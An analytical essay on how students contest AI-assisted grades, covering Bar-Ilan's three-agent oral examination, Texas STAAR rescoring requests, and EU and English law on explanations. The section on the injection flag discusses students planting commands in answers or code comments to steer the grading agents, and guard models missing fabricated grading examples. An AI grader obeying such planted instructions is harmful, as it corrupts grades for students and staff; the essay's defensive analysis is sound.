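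The course needed a new way to grade because its automatic tests hardly distinguished between students. In the previous year, 62.5 percent of 272 students averaged exactly 100 on four programming exercises. Under the new system, students could use AI to write their code, but they had to be able to explain it. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *At Bar-Ilan They No Longer Ask Whether the Student Used AI*, reports that the university's management wants to extend the system to the whole campus.

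### Three agents and a fixed formula

Each examination lasted 16 minutes, and students typed answers to three questions on a locked-down computer. About a third of the class took the examination on the first exercise, the rest took it on the second, and everyone was due to take it on the third. This produced 461 grades from 546 sittings, as some students sat more than once.

Sarne and colleagues built the system from three agents. All three ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but each had its own instructions and saw different material:

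- The examiner read the student's code, asked about specific lines and scored each answer from 1 to 5. A good answer led to a harder question.
- The Code Reviewer saw the assignment and the code, but not the examination, and produced a code score.
- The Grader saw the assignment and the transcript, rescored every answer and produced an oral score. It saw only those lines of code that the examiner had quoted.

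This arrangement was meant to stop tidy code from raising the mark for a poor explanation, or a fluent explanation from raising the mark for poor code. The separation was incomplete because the Grader received the scores from the examiner, which had read the code, and the Code Reviewer's opinion on how machine-written the code looked. That opinion was for a separate judgment about authorship, which went to staff and did not count toward the grade.

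A fixed formula combined the two scores:

$$\text{grade} = 0.75 \times \text{oral score} + 0.25 \times \text{code score}$$

One student's program contained an empty signal handler, a function that runs when the operating system interrupts a program. The examiner asked why the program did its printing outside the handler. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, that the usual printing function is unsafe inside a handler, and got a 3. The next two answers earned a 4 and a 5. A fixed table converts the average score and question difficulty into a range of oral scores, here 90 to 96, and the Grader assigned 91. With a code score of 82, the median for that exercise, the grade would be 0.75 × 91 + 0.25 × 82 = 88.75, which rounds to 89.

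Anyone who doubts the 89 can trace it back to the 3, and then to the answer that earned the 3. The choice of 91 within the range is harder to check. All but one of the ranges in the table are 5 to 14 points wide, so the Grader's choice can change the final grade by as much as 10 points. Bar-Ilan has not released the agents' instructions, so a student can't check whether the Grader followed them.

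A voice examination at New York University combines its graders' scores differently. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) had three LLMs score each transcript independently and then revise their scores after reading one another's. The revision may correct one model's mistake, but a student who wants to contest the result would have to work out how the models influenced one another and whether the changes were justified.

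### What students contested

Students had a week to appeal by email and had to state their grounds. Staff sent the transcript to those who asked for it. The teaching assistants decided the appeals after the examination period and corrected the course grade when they accepted an appeal.

These terms resemble the general rules in Bar-Ilan University's *Exam policy* (2025), which also gives students seven days to appeal and lets instructors reject an appeal if the student argues only that they deserve a higher grade. But the policy does not allow appeals against ordinary oral exams, which the university holds only in exceptional cases for individual students. The policy gives no reason, but one may be that a spoken exam often leaves nothing to re-examine, whereas the AI examination left a record of every question and answer.

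The questions in a transcript could also help students who haven't been examined yet, though that risk seems to have been small here. The most common topic came up in 19 to 31 percent of sittings, depending on the exercise, but students who sat later did not score higher. The examiner built its questions around each student's own code, so a classmate's transcript would have been of limited use. Sarne and colleagues don't report how many students asked for a transcript, so these results are only indirect evidence about the risk of releasing them.

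Twenty-one students filed the 23 appeals. The appeals amounted to 5 percent of the 461 grades, compared with about 22 percent of the papers at Gebze. The teaching assistants upheld 16 appeals, two of them in part, and rejected seven. Eighteen appeals contested only the code review, four contested both the code review and the oral examination, and one contested only the oral examination.

The teaching assistants upheld all five appeals that contested the oral examination. In one appeal on the first two exercises, a switch between Hebrew and English had garbled the student's answer. A person reading the transcript could recognize that kind of garbling, even if the software had treated the answer as wrong.

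All five appeals succeeded, which suggests that these students had chosen their cases well, but with so few appeals, the underlying success rate could be as low as about 50 percent. The teaching assistants also knew what the software had decided and what the student wanted, and nobody marked the same answers without knowing this. The appeals are weak evidence of whether the other 456 oral scores were sound. The teaching assistants read samples of them and thought they were, but no human examiner graded the students independently.

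Of the 23 appeals, 22 contested the code review, which was worth only a quarter of the grade. One possible explanation is that a deduction for code rests on a specific claim that a student can check. Another is that students who did badly in the oral examination could ask to retake it.

### One fault and 148 deductions

The third exercise asked students to handle signals and schedule processes in C, and staff supplied a faulty file with the assignment. In 148 of the 216 reviews for that exercise, the Code Reviewer deducted points for the fault as if the student had caused it. Thirteen students appealed because of this mistake. Staff then added 7 points to the code score of every affected student, including those who had not appealed.

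Sarne and colleagues do not explain why the other 68 reviews did not include the deduction. Some students may have repaired the file, or the Code Reviewer may have missed the fault. In a test on 49 sittings, five repeated reviews of the same code never differed by more than 3 points, so asking the same model to regrade the work would probably have produced the same deduction. Correcting it required someone to realize that the faulty file came from the staff.

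Because the code score counted for a quarter of the exercise grade, the correction was worth

$$0.25 \times 7 = 1.75$$

points out of 100, which becomes one or two points after rounding. If the exercise had counted for 10 percent of the course, the correction would have changed the course grade by less than 0.2 points. Many students may have noticed the mistake and decided that it wasn't worth an email. Some may also have worried about losing marks, since the university's general policy lets an instructor lower an exam grade on appeal. Sarne and colleagues mention no such risk for these exercises.

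Other students probably never realized that they had grounds to appeal. Liam Roselle could disprove the feedback on the psychology assignment by pointing to the studies on the page, but a Bar-Ilan student who checked the code would have found that it did contain the fault. The deduction was wrong only because someone else had written the file, so the accurate feedback could have convinced students that they deserved to lose the points.

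Confidence may have mattered too. In *Ask and You Shall Receive*, Li and Zafar (2023) found that male students at a large American public university were 18.6 percent more likely than female students to receive favorable grade changes from instructors. In an experiment, men were also willing to pay more than women for a regrade. In an earlier working paper, Li and Zafar (2020) attributed almost half of that difference to confidence, personality and uncertainty about one's own ability. They also found that men gained from asking more often only when regrades were cheap. An institution that corrects marks only for students who ask will partly reward a willingness to ask, which the Bar-Ilan course avoided by correcting all 148 scores.

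Studies rarely show how many students had good grounds for an appeal. In this course 148 did, and at most 13 of them (9 percent) appealed. In Li and colleagues' Illinois survey the figure was 53 percent, but students there only had to press a button. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a grader is accurate, particularly when each mistake has little effect on the grade.

Even so, a few complaints can expose an error that affects many people. Suppose each affected student has a 9 percent chance of appealing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will appeal is then about 38 percent if the error affects five students, about 85 percent if it affects 20, and practically 100 percent if it affects 148. Real students talk to one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a widespread error would still be more likely to come to light than an isolated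 one.

When a student appeals a grading error, other students with the same error benefit only if staff look for them. Under the university's policy, instructors regrade only the questions that an appeal mentions. That makes sense when one marker has misread one answer, but software may have made the same mistake hundreds of times. Bar-Ilan's system stored the code, the transcript, the score for each answer and the Code Reviewer's full output for every sitting, so staff could search other sittings for the same deduction. Sarne and colleagues don't say whether the appeals first alerted staff to the fault, though that seems likely.

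The correction covered every student who had lost points for the fault, so it may even have helped students whose appeals failed. The five successful appeals about the oral examination seem to have concerned the first two exercises. If so, the teaching assistants upheld at most 11 of the 13 appeals about the supplied file and rejected at least two. They may have rejected requests for more than the 7 points, or decided some cases before they saw the pattern.

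Students can also appeal as a group. According to a notice from an operating systems course at the Technion (2025), another Israeli university, staff accepted a "collective appeal" about a homework assignment and lowered the deduction for unexplained answers to 5 points. With a collective appeal, students don't each have to make the same case, which is especially useful when each stands to gain only a point or two.

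### Taking the examination again

A dissatisfied Bar-Ilan student could also ask to retake the oral examination. The teaching assistant who handled these requests reports granting all of them. Courses at the university with a final exam must offer a second date, and the latest mark counts. This course followed the same rule.

More than twice as many students retook an examination as appealed. Four students retook examinations on two exercises, so the table counts each student's result on each exercise separately.

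| | Appeal | Retake |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used it | 21 | 54 |
| What the student had to do | State grounds within a week | Ask, then sit another examination |
| What it could correct | Code score or oral score | Mainly the oral score |
| Results | 16 of 23 upheld, two of them in part | 45 of 58 oral scores rose, 12 fell, one stayed the same |

Some students sat the same examination three times, which brought the number of retakes to 70. From the first sitting to the last, the oral score rose by a median of 11 points. An 11-point rise adds 8.25 points to the exercise grade, nearly five times as much as the correction for the faulty file. But students could not change their code after the deadline, so a retake could not fix an unfair code deduction. That may be another reason so many appeals concerned the code review.

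Some of the rise probably reflects learning. A student who has struggled to explain a function has every reason to study it before the next attempt, and this is exactly what the course wanted. But students usually asked for a retake after a low score, and such scores tend to rise the second time by chance alone, as some may have done at Gebze. This effect is called regression to the mean. If scores on both attempts have the same average and spread, the expected rise is

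$$(1-r)(\mu-x)$$

where $x$ is the first score, $\mu$ is the class average and $r$ is the correlation between attempts. Students' oral scores on two different exercises correlated at 0.31. With that value, a student who first scored 16 points below average would gain 11 points through regression alone. Two examinations on the same code should agree more closely than that. If the correlation were 0.6, the expected rise would be about 6 points, which would leave more room for learning. Sarne and colleagues do not report the correlation for repeated examinations on the same code, so the shares due to luck and learning are unknown.

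The Grader's marking contributes little to this luck. When the researchers had it mark 50 stored transcripts five more times, the scores for a typical sitting stayed within 1 point of each other. But a new examination brings new questions, and students may know one part of their program better than another.

Retakes gave unlucky students another chance without requiring them to prove a mistake. But lucky students could keep their first score, and unlucky students who didn't ask for a retake were left with theirs. The risk of a lower mark discouraged students from retaking the exam just to get the best of several scores, but it also discouraged cautious students who had good reason to try again. Examining everyone twice and averaging the scores would treat students more equally. Sarne and colleagues recommend basing a grade on more than one sitting, partly because another sitting is cheap,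 with the AI models costing at most $1.37 per sitting on average.

When students retake an examination instead of appealing, grading errors can go unnoticed. If the Grader marks a correct answer wrong, a retake may restore that student's mark, but no teaching assistant reads the original answer, and other students who gave similar answers keep their low scores. Some of the 54 students who retook the examination may have had a justified complaint about the first one. Staff could check by reading a sample of the transcripts from the sittings that students asked to replace, since the system kept them.

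### The injection flag

The examiner had instructions to ignore any commands in a student's answer and to flag them for the Grader and staff. A flag did not change the score by itself. Flagging worked when the team tested it before the course, and the examiner raised no flags in the 546 sittings.

The result is reassuring about false accusations, since the flag accused no honest student of planting instructions. It is less informative about how many students tried. If the flag detects a share $d$ of attempts, zero detections in 546 sittings mean that, with about 95 percent confidence, the share of sittings with an attempt is below roughly

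$$\frac{3}{546\,d}$$

This limit is 0.5 percent for a perfect flag and 5.5 percent for one that catches one attempt in ten. Sarne and colleagues don't report how many kinds of injection they tested or how many the flag caught, so the right value of $d$ is unknown. It can vary greatly with the kind of injection. In the Michigan State experiment, one guard model caught nearly all handwritten injections but hardly any fabricated grading examples.

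The flag also did not cover ordinary padding, so a student who tried it would not have set off any warning. Students who typed more words tended to get higher oral scores on all three exercises, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44. This doesn't show that padding worked, because longer answers often explain more.

Students wrote their programs before the examination, away from its cameras, and both the examiner and the Code Reviewer read those files. A comment in the code could have given either one an instruction, but Sarne and colleagues describe the flag only for instructions in answers. The course kept the submitted code, so staff could still search it for such comments.

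## Rescoring requests in Texas state tests

In spring 2026, Texas school districts made 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Menchaca (2026) reported these figures for The Texas Tribune in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Software grades most written answers on these tests, but people had originally graded 42 percent of the answers whose scores were raised, so the increases are not all evidence against the software.

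In Texas, school districts decide whether to request rescoring, whereas at Bar-Ilan students decided whether to appeal. The districts pay for requests that fail and may gain from those that succeed.

### How an answer reaches a human scorer

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the system that began that December. The scoring engine is trained on human-scored answers, about 3,000 essays according to The Austin Chronicle. It then scores every answer written in English, and people also score at least a quarter of them. When a person has scored an answer, the person's score stands. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests.

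The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the scoring of 9.7 million answers to eight essay questions and 16 short-answer questions. An essay can earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. When people score an essay, two readers each award up to half the points. If they differ by more than a point, an expert's score counts double. The automated scoring engine copies this with two models, one trained on the first readers' scores and the other on the second readers'.

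| Why an answer went to a person | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| The engine had low confidence in its score | 16.4% |
| Unfamiliar vocabulary or an unusual score | 2.3% |

The engine's confidence is the estimated chance that its score matches the one a person would give. The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence go to human scorers. The share was higher in 2024 because the contractor retrained the engine after the tests, and answers flagged by either version went to human scorers. The scorers don't see the engine's score, which avoids the bias that the AI label caused among the Greek teachers.

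In spring 2024, the software gave a zero to about 10 percent of essays, or roughly 320,000, without any person reading them. Most had fewer than nine words or consisted almost entirely of text copied from the reading passage or the question. The random check seems to have skipped these essays, because it covered 9 percent of all essays, which is a tenth of the remaining 90 percent. Most surely deserved a zero, but probably only a rescoring request would have revealed a mistaken one.

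A month before the spring tests, the Texas Education Agency told districts in a letter, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), that essays with just a few words or mostly copied text went to trained human scorers. The rules may have changed between the December and spring tests, but a district that relied on the letter would have thought that someone had read such essays in the spring too.

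The automatic zeros also block some of the tricks that worked on e-rater and Edgenuity, such as repeating text or pasting in the question. The agency has published the limits, including the rule that an essay with 80 percent copied text gets a zero. A pupil who knows them gains little, because an essay just long enough to avoid an automatic zero still has to earn points, and a very short essay that scores above the minimum goes to an expert.

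### The rise in zeros

Zeros on written answers rose sharply on the first computer-graded tests, in December 2023. NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system* reports that superintendents from districts of all sizes asked for an explanation. The Texas Education Agency attributed the increase to a new rubric that results in more zeros, not to the scoring engine. Officials also told the Texas Tribune that many of the students who took the December test were retaking it.

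The rubric is strict. An essay with a controlling idea can get a zero for ideas if it has no introduction or conclusion and hardly any development. An essay that gets a zero for ideas also gets a zero for conventions, no matter how good its grammar is.

The spring 2024 random check also supports the agency. On all eight essay questions, people gave zeros for ideas more often than the engine did on the same essays. On the fifth-grade question, people gave a zero to 47 percent of the essays and the engine to 38 percent. These figures leave out the automatic zeros and come from a later test, so they can't rule out a fault in December. But they make it unlikely that the engine was generally harsher than people.

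Districts couldn't easily check the December zeros on their own. The agency gave them counts of blank, unscorable and zero-scored essays, and let them book appointments to read the zero-scored essays that contained text. At those appointments, it would not discuss the scoring, explain the rubric or take rescoring requests, because it might reuse the questions.

### One request in five

Districts made 2,758 rescoring requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, requests tripled but the number of raised scores only doubled, so the success rate fell from about 31 percent to 21 percent. The additional requests, about 43,000, produced about 6,650 more raised scores, or roughly one for every six requests.

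Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the rise in requests as a sign that teachers who read their pupils' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Tribune's report, quotes White. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, instead attributes the rise to superintendents and the media making it better known that districts can ask for rescoring. The falling success rate fits Matney's explanation somewhat better, since districts new to the process would probably add many weaker cases. The state had also begun rescoring some essays automatically, which may have changed which ones were left for districts to contest. If the 13,300 raised scores include any from that automatic process, fewer than one in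 five requests succeeded.

Even a success rate of one in five may reflect little more than ordinary disagreement between graders. In the 2024 random check, the engine and the human readers gave the same ideas score to only 54 percent of essays. Their averages were close, so people probably scored about a fifth of the essays higher than the engine and slightly more than a fifth lower. The state does not lower scores after a rescore, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A district that submitted engine-scored essays at random could therefore expect higher ideas scores on about a fifth of them and no lower scores on the rest.

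That estimate is rough, because the people who rescore essays may work differently from the first readers, and the requests also covered short answers. The engine's scores matched human scores on 96 percent of the one-point answers and 78 percent of the two-point answers, so rereading those answers would raise fewer scores. If short answers made up many of the requests, 21 percent would be more than I would expect from chance disagreement alone.

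Some success rates are too high to be explained by ordinary disagreement. Cave (2025), in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, an article for a Texas teachers' association, reports that 35 percent of the Dallas district's requests in 2025 led to higher scores. For third-grade tests, the figure was 85 percent in Dallas and, at the time, 70 percent statewide. Something probably went wrong with the scoring of at least one third-grade question. If so, third-graders in districts that didn't request rescoring may have lost points too, like the Bar-Ilan students who lost points for the faulty file but didn't appeal.

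The engine might have caused the third-grade problem. In the 2024 random check, the engine gave full marks for conventions to 9 percent of third-grade essays, while people gave them to 16 percent. But that check involved a different question, and Cave doesn't say whether software or people first scored the tests whose scores rose in 2025.

The state prefers to cite the share of all written answers on the 2026 reading tests whose scores changed, which was less than 0.5 percent, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). Neither this figure nor the much larger 21 percent is an error rate, because nobody reread most of the other answers after scores came out.

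### Did computers or people make more mistakes?

Computers had first graded 58 percent of the scores that the state raised in 2026. That sounds bad for the engine until one remembers that it grades most of the answers. In spring 2024 the engine produced 72 percent of final scores and people produced 28 percent. If the shares were similar in 2026, a score from a person was nearly twice as likely to be raised as a score from the engine:

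$$\frac{0.42/0.28}{0.58/0.72} \approx 1.9$$

This doesn't show that people made more mistakes, either. Nearly six in ten of the answers people scored in 2024 were sent to them because the engine's score had a low confidence rating. Many such answers fall on the border between two scores, and human readers disagree about them more often. Two readers gave the same score for ideas to 64 percent of the essays in the random check but 54 percent of the low-confidence ones. People would therefore have had more scores raised on review even if they scored as reliably as the engine.

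Districts also chose which answers to submit. Comparing success rates would require knowing at least how many of the 64,489 requests concerned answers the engine had scored. The table shows how much the comparison depends on that number, assuming each request involved one answer and one original grader.

| Share of requests about engine-scored answers | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
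|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 45% | 27% | 16% |

Even with the true share, the result would cover only the answers that districts submitted. If districts were more willing to submit weak cases when the engine had scored the answer, the engine would look better than it was. And because the state never lowers a score, the figures don't measure how many marks were too high. David DeMatthews, another University of Texas researcher, told The Austin Chronicle that the results of earlier rescoring were a cause for concern but not decisive evidence that automated grading was lowering scores.

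A fair test would start with a random sample of answers that nobody had complained about, including the automatic zeros. The engine and an ordinary human scorer would each mark every answer. A panel of experts who had seen neither mark would decide what score each answer deserved, and the state could count how often each grader scored too low or too high. The state could also mix randomly chosen answers in with those that districts submit for rescoring. If 20 percent of the random answers went up and 21 percent of the submitted ones did, the districts would have done little better than chance at picking answers whose scores would rise.

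The state already collects much of this in its random check. In spring 2024, the first model matched the first reader's score for ideas on 66 percent of essays, and the second model matched the second reader's on 69 percent, slightly more often than the two readers matched each other (64 percent). But the engine's final ideas score, which combines the two models, differed from the human score by at least two points out of 6 on 7 to 13 percent of essays, depending on the question.

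These results are reassuring about the average but have some weaknesses. They measure agreement with readers who are often wrong, and about a sixth of the essays in the random check had also been used to retrain or test the engine. Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, carried out the analysis. The sample is two years older than the 2026 requests. Under a 2025 law, the state will begin replacing STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Spring 2027 is therefore probably the last chance to run a better comparison on the full set of spring tests.

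### Who can ask, and who pays

A parent who doubts a score has to go through the school district, whose testing staff file the request with the state through an online system during a set period. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, the state's guide for these staff, says each request needs a purchase order number and costs the district $50 if the score doesn't improve. A family therefore needs a district that has the money and staff and thinks the case is worth pursuing.

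Families may also have very little time to seek a rescore. For the December 2025 tests, districts could request rescores from January 15 to 29, but results were due on the online portal for families by January 28, according to a Texas Education Agency (2026) bulletin. The agency had adjusted these dates for that round. A parent who first saw the score on January 28 would have had until the next day to persuade the district to request a rescore.

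The report card gives total points and a performance level but doesn't explain why an essay received its score. The rubrics are public, as are the short-answer scoring guides for tests that the state has released. A teacher with the essay and the rubric can argue that the essay deserved a higher score. But nobody receives a written reason that they could disprove, the way Liam Roselle disproved the feedback on the psychology assignment. The guide lists images of pupils' essays among the final spring reports, which come after the period for corrections. Districts can see test questions and results earlier, and White's comment suggests that teachers also read the essays.

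In 2026 more than 250 districts and charter networks filed requests, about a fifth of those in Texas. If the state charged for every request that didn't raise a score, the total bill was about

$$(64{,}489 - 13{,}300) \times \$50 \approx \$2.6\text{ million}$$

That is about $190 for each score raised. The agency says that scoring all the essays by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, so districts may be paying part of what the state saves. Large districts can pay more easily. The Dallas district submitted more than 5,100 tests in 2026, and with 34 percent of the scores raised, its bill would have been about $170,000.

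Reported costs can overstate what districts paid. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram cites a television report that the Arlington district spent over $200,000 on more than 4,000 rescores in 2025. The district submitted 4,370 requests, which at $50 each would have cost $218,500 if no score had improved. But 38 of its schools later received higher accountability scores, so the $200,000 was probably the total before the state waived the fee for successful requests.

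Pupils in districts that didn't request rescoring may have been graded no more accurately than pupils in districts that did. In the spring 2024 analysis, the engine's average essay scores were within 0.04 standard deviations of the human averages for every group compared, including pupils from poor families and those still learning English. Rescoring that depends on local money and staff can create differences between pupils that the engine's scoring didn't cause.

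### The district's interest and the pupil's

A point or two can decide whether a pupil graduates or has to take extra lessons, and it can also change a school's rating. Texas grades schools and districts from A to F, largely on test results, and repeated failing ratings can lead the state to take over a district. Dallas officials estimated that requested and automatic rescores together helped five schools get a better rating in 2026, four of them moving from a C to a B.

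These interests often coincide, but a district has most reason to pay for a rescore when the result might move its ratings. The North East district in San Antonio reviewed its pupils' scores and decided not to request any rescores because they wouldn't help scores or school ratings. If a pupil there had unfairly lost a point but stayed above every important threshold, the wrong score would have stood.

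A district can also gain by asking for rescores even if it doesn't think the scores are wrong. Suppose ordinary disagreement between graders raises one in five essay scores on rescoring. A district that submits 5,000 essays could then expect about 1,000 higher scores for $200,000 in fees, with no risk that any score will fall. The effect would resemble gaming, as it does when students persuade an LLM on appeal. The fee discourages this, especially in poor districts.

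Since December 2025 the state has automatically rescored an essay when the pupil is within one point of the next performance level. This costs districts nothing and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. One district told the Tribune that it requested rescoring for pupils who were two points away, so the automatic rescoring may have left it more money for those requests. But pupils who have just passed get no second reading that could lower their scores. Some pupils will move up because the second reader was generous, so pass rates will rise a little even if the first scores were right on average.

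A statewide review can correct errors without favoring districts that ask for rescoring. In September 2026 the state announced that about 27,200 pupils would receive extra credit on questions that call for a typed number, word or phrase, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The scoring engine had graded none of these answers. Subject experts had looked for answers marked too strictly under the original rules, such as "ferst" where the right answer was "first". Districts didn't have to request or pay for the review, which covered more than 1.6 million tests and raised scores for twice as many pupils as the year's rescoring requests did.

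## What the law lets a student demand

In the European Union, England and the United States, the law does more to help students find out how they got a mark than to get it changed. A student in the European Union can demand a marked exam script directly. English students have a weaker right to see their scripts, and American students have a weaker right to an explanation. In Texas, a parent needs the school district's help to get a test score reviewed.

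| | European Union | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script | A copy, with the marker's comments | The marker's comments, but not the answers | A chance to inspect stored records |
| The reasons | Yes, if software alone made an important decision | Much the same | No general right |
| A human decision | Usually, if software alone made an important decision | Much the same | Only if the school's own rules offer one |
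| A changed mark | Depends on national law | Almost always up to the university | Almost always up to the school |

### Scripts and explanations in the European Union

Most of these European rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, normally free and within a month.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, established that exam scripts are personal data. Nowak had failed the same exam four times and asked the accountants' institute for his last script. The institute replied that a script was not personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed. It reasoned that the answers show what a candidate knows and how they think, and that the examiner's comments record an opinion of the candidate's performance. The case arose under an older law, but the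 GDPR defines personal data in much the same way.

Under *Nowak*, candidates can't use the right to correct inaccurate data to change a wrong answer, because the answer is an accurate record of what they wrote. They could seek a correction if, for example, the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts. The right of access doesn't cover the exam questions, which aren't the candidate's data.

In 2022, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the GDPR entitled a law graduate to free copies of eight exam papers and the examiners' reports, 348 pages in all. The exam office had wanted to charge €69.70.

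The same reasoning should cover a rationale that an LLM wrote about a student's answer, even if the software stored it without showing it to the student. That could include rationales like those Habibullah and colleagues found, which itemized partial credit for work that was given a zero.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. A failing grade on a degree exam would very likely qualify, but a lost point on homework would not. An institution can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, present their side and contest the decision. In the third, the authorizing law has to provide suitable safeguards. Public universities would probably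 rely on such a law, so their students' rights may differ by country.

A university might reply that its software only suggests marks and that teachers decide. The Court of Justice considered a similar defense in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay loans, and said the banks made the decisions. The Court ruled that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the customer an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

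An AI grader's mark could count as a decision for the same reason if teachers nearly always approve it. The Court has not applied the ruling to grades, and a university could point out that a teacher who has the student's answer can mark it again, while a bank can't recalculate SCHUFA's score. It would then matter a great deal whether the teacher actually re-marks the answer.

When Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the Court explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated assessment. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the data into that result. A complicated formula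 would not be enough. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much the customer could see.

For a feature-based grader, a university could probably meet this standard by listing the features that most affected the essay's score. This is harder with an LLM, because its written reasons may not show how it produced the mark. Yamamura and Ganguli found that their model's score was largely determined before it wrote its analysis.

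The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. As discussed earlier, such counterfactual explanations seldom show that a mark was wrong. But the Court also said that explanations are meant to let people contest decisions, so a student could argue that a grade needs a fuller explanation.

Whether the mark then changes depends on national law, and German law is unusually generous to students. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1991 that, in exams for entry to a profession, examiners may not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and the candidate supports it with weighty arguments. An LLM grader would violate this rule if it rejected such an answer just because it differed from the model answer. Candidates can also require the examiners to reconsider a mark in response to specific objections.

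### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't help a student whose teacher really makes the decision but takes the software's advice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 would cover many of these cases. It allows AI grading but sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those intended "to evaluate learning outcomes".

In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for comments on its interpretation of that phrase. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a grader as high-risk if its marks count toward a final grade, but not software that only gives feedback for learning. This is a narrow reading, because the Act expressly includes cases where the results are used to steer a student's learning.

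A provider can't escape the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, but it can matter whether the software or the teacher grades first. In examples on the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, software that proposes grades is high-risk. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in grades that teachers have already given can be exempt, as can a calculator that averages a student's marks. The draft guidelines also treat linked components as one system if they jointly influence the decision, so a system of three agents like Bar-Ilan's would count as one grader in the EU.

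Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for organizations that use AI, points out that this right applies even if a human helped make the decision. The university or school has to give the explanation, using information from the software's provider.

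The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties that matter to students, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they published the first of the standards for high-risk systems only in October 2026.

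| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institutions must support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form than the original |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | Formally applies since August 2, 2026, but may have no effect yet |
| Human oversight, accuracy standards, record-keeping, and telling students that a high-risk system is in use | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
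| The same duties for existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, unless a significant design change brings them forward |
| The same duties for other existing systems | Only after a significant change in design |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet, because the EU postponed the section of the Act that defines high-risk systems but not the article itself. A student could argue that the right already applies, since grading is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A university could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The university's argument seems slightly stronger. Even if the student won, the provider would not have to supply the information needed for an explanation until December 2027 at the earliest.

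The exception for existing systems could last much longer. If a provider sells a grader to one private school before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterward without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, but the amending law doesn't settle that. For now, a European student who wants the reasons for a mark should rely on the GDPR.

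### Academic judgement in England

English students have less access to their own answers. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 exempts what candidates write in an exam from the right of access. Students can still ask for the examiner's comments. The *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* rulings came after Britain left, so British courts may consider them but don't have to follow them.

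A law passed in 2025 also rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Organizations now have more freedom to automate important decisions, but they must tell people about those decisions, let people respond, and offer human intervention on request. These safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement".

A student who wants a different mark usually has to appeal to the university first. If that fails, the student can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman. The law that created the OIA's role bars it from considering complaints about "matters of academic judgment". English courts are also reluctant to rule on such matters. In 2000 the Court of Appeal said that any judgment it made on them would be "jejune and inappropriate".

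The rule makes sense for most human marking. An ombudsman who isn't a historian can't say whether a history essay deserved 62 or 68, and a second historian might well choose a different mark without either mark being wrong. The OIA can still examine facts and procedure, such as whether the university followed its own rules or lost part of the work.

*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Dickinson, October 2026), published on the British higher education site Wonkhe, argues that AI could move some marks out of the protected category. The OIA's definition of academic judgement covers matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so the protection depends on an expert having formed an opinion of the work. The OIA can investigate whether one did, because that is a question of fact. If software chose the mark and an academic merely approved it,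 the student is questioning whether an expert formed an opinion at all, rather than disputing that opinion.

An earlier complaint shows how the OIA might approach this question. A business student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA thought it reasonable to trust the marker's account of the marking over the result of an AI detection tool. A marker who admits using AI would instead have to describe what the software produced and how they used it.

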